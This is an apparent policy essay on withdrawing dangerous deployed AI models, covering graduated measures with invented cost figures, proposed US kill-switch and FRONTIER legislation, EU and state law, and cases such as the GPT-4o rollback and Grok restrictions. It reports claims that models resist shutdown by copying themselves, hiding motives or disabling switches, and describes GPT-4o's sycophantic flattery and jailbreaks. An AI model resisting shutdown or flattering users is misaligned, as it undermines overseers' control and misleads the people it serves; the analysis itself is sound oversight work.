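Suppose a hosted model has been on sale for four months when its provider hears that it helps with cyberattacks. The provider could classify the model's capability using the three tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. In Tier 1, a model helps people use known attack methods. In Tier 2, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. In Tier 3, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many critical systems without human help.

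If somebody on a hacking forum boasts that the model wrote a break-in tool for an old software flaw, the evidence is weak. The provider should find and block the accounts involved, search its logs for similar requests and monitor use more closely. Hackers could probably have found such a tool elsewhere, so restricting millions of other users would be out of proportion.

Now suppose the provider's staff reproduce a worse finding, in which the model, running as an agent, breaks into three of ten ordinary test networks by itself. This puts it in Tier 2, but there are no known victims. The provider should filter out requests to write attack code, except from verified defenders, and limit how long agents can run. Most customers would notice little, though some security researchers would lose a useful tool until the provider verified them.

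The evidence is strong if outside testers confirm a Tier 3 ability and attackers are already getting past the filters to use the model against power companies. The provider should then withdraw the model and move customers to a substitute that has passed the same tests. Trusted customers should also lose access if attackers could break into their accounts.

Extending the earlier cost calculation to milder measures, with invented figures throughout, shows why the best step depends on the chance of an attack. Here p is the chance that the model contributes to a major attack during a two-week investigation if the provider does nothing, and H is the damage from such an attack, $10 billion. A measure that leaves a fraction f of the risk and costs users c has an expected loss of fpH + c. Blocking accounts leaves 70 percent of the risk and costs $100,000. Filters and limits leave 30 percent and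 cost $10 million, and withdrawal with a substitute leaves 2 percent and costs $100 million.

| Measure | Weak evidence (p = 0.01%) | Moderate evidence (p = 0.5%) | Strong evidence (p = 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $1 million | $50 million | $500 million |
| Block suspect accounts | $0.8 million | $35.1 million | $350.1 million |
| Filter requests and limit agents | $10.3 million | $25 million | $160 million |
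| Withdraw the model and use a substitute | $100 million | $101 million | $110 million |

A proportionate response depends on the size of the harm as well as the strength of the evidence. A plausible but unconfirmed report of a Tier 3 ability could justify adding filters right away, while solid proof of a Tier 1 ability might justify only blocking accounts.

### Whether milder steps invite delay

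A provider with several milder options can always try another before it withdraws a model. In the example, if withdrawal were the only measure available, it would be worthwhile once p passed about 1 percent. With filters available, the threshold rises to about 3.2 percent. Postponing withdrawal in this way is justified if the filters work as well as the provider thinks.

But the provider may be wrong about its filters, and it has commercial reasons to be optimistic. If p is 2 percent, the provider expects a loss of $70 million with filters and $104 million with withdrawal, so it keeps the model on. But if the filters leave 80 percent of the risk, the expected loss with them is $170 million. Something similar happened before the Hugging Face breach, when OpenAI restarted its tests after a quick repair. After Anthropic changed its policy, the policy director of the evaluation group METR worried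 that giving up "binary thresholds" could have a "frog-boiling effect", in which danger rises gradually and no single moment forces a decision.

One argument for intermediate measures is that people seldom use a drastic option when it is the only one they have. O'Brien and colleagues offer a range of measures partly to make it easier for companies to act as a precaution. The example supports this reasoning when the evidence is moderately strong. If p is 0.5 percent, a provider whose only option is to withdraw the model does better to leave it alone, with an expected loss of $50 million. Using filters would halve that loss.

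Some fields do use drastic options, however. Nuclear reactors have automatic emergency shutdowns, and several drug companies paused trials of Covid-19 treatments or vaccines when a participant fell ill, before anyone knew whether the drug was responsible. The trials had an established procedure for deciding whether to resume. An independent safety board investigated and advised whether to restart, stay stopped or resume slowly with more tests, and regulators reviewed its advice. AI companies could set up a similar procedure, which would make stopping easier because everyone would know how to start again.

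A range of measures seems better than a full shutdown alone, provided that the rule lets a provider skip the mild ones and limits how long it can rely on them. For example, a provider could add a filter, but would have to withdraw the model after 72 hours unless an outside tester had shown that the filter worked. The provider would sometimes withdraw a model whose filter worked. But if p is 2 percent, that mistake wastes about $34 million, compared with about $66 million for keeping a model whose filter has failed.

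## Who can order a fallback, and how the order is enforced

A 72-hour limit on milder measures works only if someone can hold the provider to it. The chief executive can waive a limit set by company policy, and a customer whose contract includes the limit can usually do little more than claim damages afterwards. No federal law was written to let American officials order a dangerous model out of service. When the US government acted against two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used export controls.

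### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, 2026, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives. They argue that AI systems increasingly act on their own while nothing requires developers to be able to stop them, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). They also found the government's use of an export law in June awkward, and want the government to have clear authority and a clear process. One supporter, Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, thinks requiring a kill switch would help the industry, because customers will trust developers who can shut down their agents.

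The bill covers a company that operates an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing power and offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have together earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year. The software firm behind the dosing assistant would fall far below that figure, so the duty would rest on the model's provider.

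The revenue test works badly for new models. A model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so on a literal reading the bill would not cover it until January 2028, no matter how many hospitals were using it before then. Homeland Security could avoid this by treating all versions of a product as one technology, or by changing the definition in its yearly update. Congress could fix the problem more reliably by counting a company's revenue from all its AI models.

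Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to make rules requiring covered companies to be able to:

- stop the model from producing answers;
- cut off its users;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the system down.

Suspending a pattern of use would be a suitable response to the hospital's jailbreak. The provider could reject any request containing the dangerous wording and let nurses keep using the assistant for everything else. Companies would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it.

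After a covered incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither can veto the order. The company must then preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (records of what the system has done), tell users about the order as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department must verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or other forensic work, and report to Congress on why it acted.

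The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to decide, and a failure to answer counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order.

### Gaps in the bill

Moving users to a substitute appears only once in the bill's text, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, as the last item on a list of graduated measures that the department must consider requiring. The department could comply by considering it and deciding against it. An emergency order could arguably require a move to an earlier version, since the Secretary may order any proportionate action. But a company can't carry out that order quickly if it hasn't kept the earlier version ready.

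Customers would hear about an order only after the Secretary had issued it. The nurses might lose the assistant before anyone at the hospital received the notice. Congress could fix much of this by requiring the backup wherever a covered model supports a critical service. Under the bill, the department already has a reason to require one, because it must also consider the risk that a measure will disrupt critical infrastructure.

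The government also has to wait for an incident before it can issue an emergency order. A credible risk alone isn't enough, although Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, describes it as letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to the June episode, which began with a jailbreak report. But a jailbreak alone isn't a covered incident, so officials in the same position would have to wait or use export law again.

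The bill has no rule for when an order ends. The Secretary doesn't have to set an expiry date, review the order, or tell the provider what to fix. Suppose a provider repairs its model on the 70th day. By then, the 48-hour deadline for requesting reconsideration and the 60-day deadline for going to court have both passed. The provider can still ask the Secretary to lift the order, but the bill doesn't require an answer. Because the weights are preserved, the model can technically be restored, but that doesn't settle who must agree to it or on what evidence.

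One clause in the bill could weaken the duty to have a working switch. A breach doesn't count as a violation if a technical defect caused it and the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a faulty reporting form, but the clause also applies to the emergency provisions, so a provider whose off switch failed during a real incident might owe nothing if it repaired the switch in time. Regular tests, like the monthly ones for hospital generators, would reveal such defects earlier. The clause should exclude switches that fail in an emergency.

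### What defying an order would cost

The department could fine a company up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. It must first give the company notice and a hearing. It must also weigh how serious the violation was, whether the company acted in good faith, and whether it came forward voluntarily, so the fine may be well below the maximum.

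The maximum fine of $20 million a day comes to $7.3 billion a year. If a model brings in more than that, the fine is less than the revenue from keeping it on. The maximum fine would be nearly 15 times the revenue of a company that only just meets the bill's $500 million threshold, but a little over a third of the revenue from a model that earns $20 billion a year.

Revenue overstates what a company gains by defying a shutdown order, because turning the model off also saves the cost of running it. If running costs are half of revenue, the fine exceeds the lost profit as long as the model's annual revenue is below $14.6 billion. However, customers who leave during a shutdown may not return, so obeying may cost the company more than the profit it loses while the model is off.

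Providers at any of these revenues are unlikely to defy an order openly, because the Attorney General could ask a federal court to enforce it, and executives who ignore a judge can go to jail for contempt. The fine matters more when a company delays. The bill requires confirmation "as soon as practicable", and a provider earning $55 million a day has a financial reason to decide it needs three more days. A fine set as a share of the model's revenue would keep the largest providers from profiting from delay.

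The lower fine is probably adequate for the ordinary duty to maintain a switch. It could reach $730 million over a full year, which should be far more than building and testing the controls costs.

### The Senate's AI Emergency Button Act

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler law, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch. The company would decide when to use it, and the government would have no power to order its use, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy worried that self-improving AI systems might escape human control, and said he wanted to balance innovation with public safety.

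Leaving the decision to companies avoids political misuse of the switch, but companies have commercial reasons to delay, which is why a fallback rule is necessary. Even with a perfect switch, a provider with no obligation to use it would be in much the same position as most large providers today.

On September 16, 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected, mainly because he thought an open-ended mandate could cover AI throughout the economy, including in search engines and medicine. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. The next day he told reporters that Congress should first hear from people in the industry and debate how to regulate it, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI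 ‘kill switch’* (2026). He thought it "would be crazy" to regulate a whole industry in one day on the Senate floor.

Paul offered to set up a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused because he expected another study to cause more delay.

Paul's objection about breadth is a good one against a mandate with no clear limits, and the thresholds in the House bill largely meet it. His example is a doctor's prescription software, and most such software will never earn $500 million a year. But thresholds don't help if the software sends its questions to a large hosted model, because shutting down that model disables the software too, whether or not the law applies to the doctor. A requirement for a substitute would protect patients better than an exemption for medical software.

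Touchberry's report on the objection, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (2026), described Kennedy's effort as the latest failed attempt in Congress to advance AI legislation. Kennedy saw "no appetite" among Senate Republicans for doing anything. The day before, *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators in both parties expected no AI bill to advance, although the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just called for the industry to slow down.

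Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The House bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). There has been no public sign of progress on the Senate bill since Paul's objection. Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the session ends in early January, when all unfinished bills lapse. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on November 18, so he will be better placed to revive it if it fails.

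### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Another House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), has emergency powers that are better designed in several respects. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed it in July. Much of the bill concerns safety frameworks and outside audits, but Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

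Officials could act before an incident occurs. They could also act against a model that only its developer uses, which the Kill Switch Act doesn't clearly cover, and against a developer with no revenue. An order could apply to particular users, purposes or channels, so the Secretary could stop a model from running as an agent on the internet while hospitals kept using it. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organization, which would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours of identifying it.

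The process has two stages, a provisional order and a final order. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, but must first give the developer a chance to fix the problem unless there is no time. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the government must share the information it relied on and show that the evidence is adequate. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

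Section 8 also covers restoration, which most AI laws neglect. Every order must state the criteria for lifting it and describe any repair that would be enough. The developer can apply to have the order lifted and is entitled to an answer within 14 days. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets the criteria or the imminent risk has passed.

The main drawback is that judges could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it, so a developer might wait 45 days without a ruling on whether the danger was real. Under the Kill Switch Act, the developer could go to court on the first day, but the order could last indefinitely.

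The FRONTIER Act doesn't require a working off switch, a substitute, or notice to customers. An order could even disable a substitute, because unless the Secretary decides otherwise, it also covers any model made by changing the original's weights, such as a compressed version that a provider keeps for emergencies. This makes sense if the danger lies in the weights themselves. But if the danger is an advanced hacking ability that the compressed version lacks, the Secretary would need to know that version exists and exempt it in the order.

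The bill's maximum fine is lower than the Kill Switch Act's, at $10 million a day, or $3.65 billion a year. The bill relies more on personal penalties, and anyone who willfully violates an order could face up to 10 years in prison. A court would also have to enforce an order against a violator without requiring the usual proof that the violation would cause irreparable harm.

Federal officials, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under Section 8. A developer could sue to stop an action taken for that reason under another law, as might have happened in June. An administration could still try to avoid the clause by giving a different reason, such as keeping sensitive technology from foreigners. The clause conflicts with the Kill Switch Act, which doesn't mention it. If Congress passed both bills as introduced, a company could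 argue that a Homeland Security order based on an imminent catastrophe was unenforceable.

Obernolte and Trahan's bill is numbered H.R. 9925. Trahan published a revised outline on November 19, but the revised text hadn't appeared when Broadband Breakfast reported on it later that month. The outline dealt with a different dispute, over how far federal rules should displace state ones.

### What European regulators can already do

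The EU's AI Act already allows regulators to take AI off the market. Under the Act's narrow definitions, to "withdraw" a system is to stop anyone from supplying it, while to "recall" it can include disabling it for organizations that already use it, such as a hospital that relies on an AI assistant.

Under Article 79, a national authority with good reason to think that an AI system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's requirements, the authority orders its operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within a period the authority sets, up to 15 working days. If the operator doesn't act, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country, and other governments and the European Commission have three months to object. This works well enough for a product with a persistent flaw, but for a dosing assistant that is proposing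 overdoses, the authority would have to set a deadline of hours.

Article 93 lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model, such as the one inside the assistant, to reduce a systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. Although the article calls this a request, a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, the same as 30 days of the Kill Switch Act's highest fine, so the European penalty is harsher unless the refusal lasts longer than that.

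| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill | Bill | Law |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | European Commission |
| Basis for acting | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Time limit | None stated | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | None stated |
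| Highest fine | $20 million a day | $10 million a day | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
| Substitute for users | Regulator must consider requiring one | None | None |

Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026. The Commission doesn't seem to have removed any model from the market in the four months since. The EU has moved to postpone most duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later. An order under Article 79 normally requires a breach of the Act, so national authorities will have fewer grounds for one until those duties apply.

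### California and New York

California nearly adopted a shutdown duty two years before the federal bills, when its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. Before training a model costing more than $100 million, developers would have needed to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of training, the model and any modified versions they controlled. Companies renting out large amounts of computing power would also have needed a way to cut off customers who used it to train or run such a model.

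In one respect, SB 1047 was closer to a fallback rule than the Kill Switch Act is. It would have required each developer to write down in advance the conditions under which it would shut its model down, taking into account the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. But each developer would have chosen its own conditions, and the bill did not require a substitute for the model.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost and ignored whether they were used in high-risk settings. He said this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of any rule based only on training costs, including the Kill Switch Act. It also supports basing the duty to have a substitute on how a model is used, so that a small model setting drug doses would need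 one and a large model writing advertisements would not.

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which has no shutdown duty. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. The version the legislature originally passed would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban.

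Neither law lets a state official order a model shut down, requires a substitute, or sets conditions for restoring the model. If a California official received a report that a model was evading its monitors, SB 53 would give the official no power to stop the model. States could still add such a power. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar new state duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but its list doesn't include shutdowns or substitutes.

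### Misuse of the power and late review

An official who can shut down a company's main product can also threaten to do so to punish a critic or help a rival. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* argues that shutting down models without a formal process leads people to suspect favoritism, whatever the officials' motives. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, called the June order a "significant escalation in the politicization of AI", although he thought Anthropic had encouraged such controls by warning so often about its own technology.

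The government has good reasons for wanting discretion. Its evidence may be secret, and an attack may be hours away. It can't always hold a hearing first, and no statute will list every danger. These reasons justify letting officials act quickly, but not an order that never expires. An official can issue an order in an hour and still publish the reasons for it, or as much of them as is safe, within a month.

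The Kill Switch Act offers weak protection against orders issued on a pretext. Its definition of loss of control is so broad that an official could probably find a pretext in the records of any widely used model. The requirement that orders be proportionate helps somewhat, but the Secretary is the first to judge proportionality and also reconsiders the order. The FRONTIER Act requires written findings and the publication of final orders, but a single official appointed by the President still makes the decision. Either bill would be safer if an independent technical body had to confirm the danger within a few days.

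Even honest officials will make mistakes, and mistaken orders cost more the longer they take to correct. In the earlier invented example, a full outage cost $200 million over two weeks. If costs build up evenly, a mistaken order under the Kill Switch Act would cost about $100 million over the seven days that reconsideration can take. Under the FRONTIER Act, a mistaken provisional order could cost about $640 million over 45 days. A substitute that preserves nine-tenths of the service would reduce those losses to about $10 million and $64 million. A duty to prepare substitutes would therefore protect customers from mistaken orders as well as from dangerous models.

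Neither bill offers compensation for an order that proves unjustified, and only the company can use the special procedures for challenging one. A company may prefer not to fight a department it will have to deal with for years. A hospital that uses the model might suffer more from the order, but neither bill gives it the right to ask for an exception. A rule could let operators of critical services apply for an exception within hours if they can show that using the model in their setting is safer than losing it.

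### The military's opposite demand

Lieu wants every large provider to be able to switch its models off, but the White House wants to take that ability away from providers of military AI. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), released on June 5, 2026, directs national security agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that the agencies' personnel depend on for their missions.

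A commander can't rely on software that a vendor might turn off during an operation because of a dispute over terms of use. The Pentagon's conflict with Anthropic earlier in the year made this a practical concern. According to Just Security, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, sees an unresolved tension in the memorandum between the government's desire for as much commercial AI as possible and its fear of the restrictions that come with it. A week after releasing the memorandum, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, including allied governments that were using its models to find weaknesses in critical systems.

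The Kill Switch Act has no exception for military customers. If it became law, a provider could be legally required to maintain a switch that its military contract prohibits. The statute would prevail over a presidential memorandum, but a contracting officer who insisted on the prohibition could still cause a long dispute.

How serious the conflict is depends partly on an ambiguous phrase in NSPM-11. The words "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" come right after a reference to materially modifying a system, and they may apply only to that or also to disabling a system. If they apply to both, a provider could keep a switch for disabling the system but use it only with federal approval, and an order from Homeland Security would presumably count as approval. But the provider's night staff couldn't act on their own, even if a model was attacking other systems.

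The military could instead run its own copies on its own machines, with its own switch. That would satisfy NSPM-11, but a provider that discovered a dangerous flaw could turn off every copy except the military's. The military would then need its own fallback rule, an officer authorized to use it, and a certified substitute ready. Certification may take a year or more, so it would have to start long before anything went wrong.

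### Proving that a model is off

Anyone with an account can send the model a request to check whether the provider has cut off its customers. It is much harder to check that the provider's own staff and agents have stopped using it. Inspectors can examine server logs, network traffic and the machines' power use. But the logs come from the company under investigation, and the same machines may be running other models for legitimate reasons.

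It is hard to prove that no other copy is running. A provider's models may also run in other companies' data centers, and staff may have made copies for research or backup. The Kill Switch Act makes this harder by requiring the company to preserve the weights. This requirement is sensible, because investigators need the weights and the order may be a mistake, but it means the model can always be restarted. A rule could require the company to keep the preserved copy encrypted, with the regulator holding one of the two keys needed to decrypt it.

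The model itself may interfere with a fallback order. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that capable models can resist shutdown by copying themselves elsewhere, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and reports that people have caught models trying all three. The German broadcaster DW also mentions concerns that models may learn to bypass a switch. Providers can reduce this risk by letting staff cut the power or network connection through equipment that the model can't reach. Tests of the switch should use that equipment rather than rely on the model to obey an instruction to stop.

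DW also points out that the Kill Switch Act would still depend on profit-driven companies to cooperate. Most regulation does, but cooperation matters more here because only the provider's engineers know where every copy is running. Protecting employees who report a hidden copy might therefore help inspectors more than a larger fine would.

### Providers and customers abroad

Neither House bill limits its orders to American companies, but a fine would have little effect on a provider with no staff or assets in the United States. Homeland Security could investigate abroad only as far as applicable laws allowed, and the Kill Switch Act gives it no special power to block a foreign service that ignores an order. The department could still warn American customers, who would be safer if they had prepared to switch providers.

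An order to an American provider can affect hospitals all over the world. The Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary order a company to end access for its users, without distinguishing between American and foreign users. Foreign users would get the same notice as American ones, as far as practicable, and would have no right to petition. After the June order, the French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau said that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight", according to Just Security.

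A regulator could soften this by ordering a gradual withdrawal for critical services abroad, or by agreeing in advance with allied governments on whom to warn and how early. The EU's powers are narrower, because the Commission can remove a model only from the European market. A French hospital that relies on an American model could lose it through a decision in either Washington or Brussels, so it would be safer with a substitute that neither can withdraw, such as a dose calculator that runs on its own computers.

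## How far a deployed system can be taken back

How far anyone can withdraw a deployed system depends first on who holds the copies. If a French hospital ran a dangerous AI model on its own computers, officials in Washington and Brussels could not reach it, just as they cannot reach a dose calculator on those computers. The table lists systems from easiest to hardest to withdraw.

| System | Who has to act | What remains afterwards |
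|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The provider | Answers it has already given, and anything people built with them |
| Model served through several cloud companies | The provider and every cloud company | The model on any cloud that is slow to act |
| Model built into other firms' products | The provider, or each firm that runs its own copy | Broken products, or copies at firms that do nothing |
| Model on users' own devices | The device maker, and often the owner | Copies on devices that are offline or don't install updates |
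| Open-weight model | Everyone who has a copy | Most copies, including modified ones |
| Stolen weights | Police or intelligence agencies, if they can find the thief | Probably the thief's copy and any that the thief passed on |

Even a complete shutdown of a hosted model leaves its past work in place. Programs it wrote keep running, with any security holes they contain. Other companies may have trained models on its answers, a technique called distillation, and shutting down the original doesn't remove what those models learned.

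When several cloud companies serve the same model, withdrawing it from only some of them may achieve almost nothing. If Google cut off a Claude model an hour before Amazon did, software like GitLab's, which switches providers when one fails, would send customers to the same model on Amazon. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to be careful with partners that have access to a model's weights. A contract could require each cloud company to switch a model off within a few minutes, and require both the company and the developer to practice doing so.

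The dosing assistant sends every question to the model's provider, so the provider can stop it without anyone else's help. If the software firm instead ran a licensed copy on its own servers, the provider would have to persuade the firm to act or take it to court. Either way, the firm may be the only one that knows which hospitals to warn.

Stolen weights are the hardest to recover because whoever has them won't cooperate. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about two weeks somebody had leaked them online. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people had already shared them widely. If a developer withdraws the hosted version after a theft, the thief can still use the stolen copy, while defenders lose a useful tool. Withdrawing it may still be the right choice if the thief is using the stolen copy to develop jailbreaks that also work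 on the hosted version.

### Car recalls and remote updates

Car recalls give some idea of how many copies of a dangerous model would stay in use on people's own devices after it was withdrawn. In the United States, owners have typically taken in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of recalled cars for repair. The share is lower for older cars, whose current owners are harder to trace.

Manufacturers can update a car's software remotely, without a trip to the garage, but the update may not fix the problem. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, and sent them a remote update that added controls to its Autopilot driver-assistance system. The following April, the US road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because updated cars had continued to crash. It noted that owners had to opt in to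 part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it.

Suppose ten million phones carry a faulty model. If owners had to act, as in a car recall, and 70 percent did, three million phones would keep the fault. If an automatic update reached 98 percent, 200,000 would keep it. The maker could disable the model on most of those by designing it to stop working unless the phone renews the model's permission every week. That would be acceptable for a photo editor, but a drug pump in a rural clinic might stop because its internet connection had failed. It would be better for the pump to fall back to fixed dose limits when the permission runs out.

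### The GPT-4o rollback and removal

OpenAI controls every copy of its hosted models, and in April 2025 it rolled back a faulty update within days. The update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday OpenAI began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back first, and paying users got it later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's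 *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

OpenAI thinks the problem came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the new signal weakened the existing signal that had kept flattery in check. The update did well on the usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery at that stage and released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

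The rollback worked because the previous version was still available and flattered people less. But it took a day even on servers that OpenAI controlled, which is too long for a system used in a hospital ward. The change to the system prompt was faster and milder. A fallback rule could follow the same sequence, changing the instructions within the hour and restoring the older version as soon as it is ready.

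The next withdrawal of GPT-4o was technically simple, but it didn't last. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed several older models, including GPT-4o, from ChatGPT without notice. Many users protested. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others missed it as they would a friend. The next day, Sam Altman said paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back, and he soon admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

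OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, not because it had found the model dangerous, so restoring it after users protested was reasonable. Users would probably have protested about as much if the reason had been safety. A model that flatters people may even be harder to withdraw than one that insults them, because the flattery is part of what users like about it. A provider could announce the removal early and help users move their work, but if the model were harming some of them, the provider would have to resist the others' demands to restore it.

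### How regulators restricted Grok

The regulators who acted against Grok had the opposite problem, because its provider could have changed the system at any time but was slow to do so. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could, with a few words, get the chatbot to undress real people in photos. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok made at least 23,000 sexualized images of children.

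Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, 2026, and Malaysia did so the next day. They were the first countries to ban access to it, according to *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026). ContentAsia reported that the Philippines blocked Grok on January 16 and lifted the block on January 21. Malaysia restored access after 12 days and Indonesia after 22.

X first limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers, but other users could still make a few images of people in bikinis before X asked them to pay, according to NPR's *Elon Musk’s X faces bans and investigations over nonconsensual bikini images* (2026). On January 14, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, but the separate Grok app and website still could. At the end of the month, X sent Indonesia a letter promising stronger technical protections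 and limits on sensitive features, according to ContentGrip's *Indonesia lifts Grok ban under strict conditions*. The Indonesian ministry warned that it would reimpose the ban if it found violations, Marketing-Interactive reported.

These blocks got concessions quickly, but they were crude. Only the company could turn off just the image editing, so the governments had to block the whole chatbot, and anyone with a VPN could get around the blocks. Indonesia also restored access based largely on X's promises. People were still making sexual deepfakes with Grok in June. It would have been better to restore access only after an outside tester had sent Grok a few hundred requests of the kind that caused the scandal, through the app and website as well as X, and confirmed that it refused them.

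Britain investigated X rather than imposing a block. The media regulator Ofcom (2026) opened its case on January 12 and kept it open after X announced new restrictions. X could be fined up to 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, and a court could block the site, according to Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026). Nine months later, Ofcom disclosed further restrictions on Grok and began deciding whether X had met its legal duties. Grok had still been generating sexualized images when users stated that the people in them hadn't consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), which cites Reuters.

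The European Commission's investigation was also still open in early December, when an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect. Vergnolle doubts that new bans help much if regulators don't vigorously enforce the rules they already have. EU law already required X to assess the risks of its services, but X didn't assess Grok in any of its three annual reports, and in one it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a low risk. A long investigation gives the company a fair hearing and makes the regulator's decision more likely to survive in court. The length would be easier to defend if the regulator could order the company to turn off one feature while it investigates.

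### Why a recall can't reach open weights

If Grok's image generator had been an open-weight model, X could not have changed the copies that other people were running. A downloaded copy has no connection to the company that made the model. The company can delete its download page, publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but it can't make them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most capable models for the British government. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists what a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights: detecting misuse, improving safeguards as people find weaknesses in them, controlling who has access, and withdrawing the model. The developer loses these options permanently, and anyone with the weights can also remove the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, often easily. Removing it was hardly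 necessary in AISI's tests, where the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks but complied after the testers repeated the request a few times.

Modified copies make a recall harder still. People compress open models, retrain them for special purposes and merge them with others, then publish the results under new names. Only some of these copies will have the original's fault, and nobody has a complete list of them to check. A hospital that bought a product based on one of them may not know which model the copy came from.

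Hosting sites and cloud companies can still limit the use of a dangerous open model. A site such as Hugging Face can delete the original and the copies it recognizes. Cloud companies can stop offering the model as a ready-made service and ban customers from running it on rented machines, though they can't easily see what runs there. These steps matter because the largest open models need expensive server chips that few people own. Such limits would affect many ordinary businesses, which tend to get their models from well-known services and follow the rules, but would do less to stop a criminal who saved a copy.

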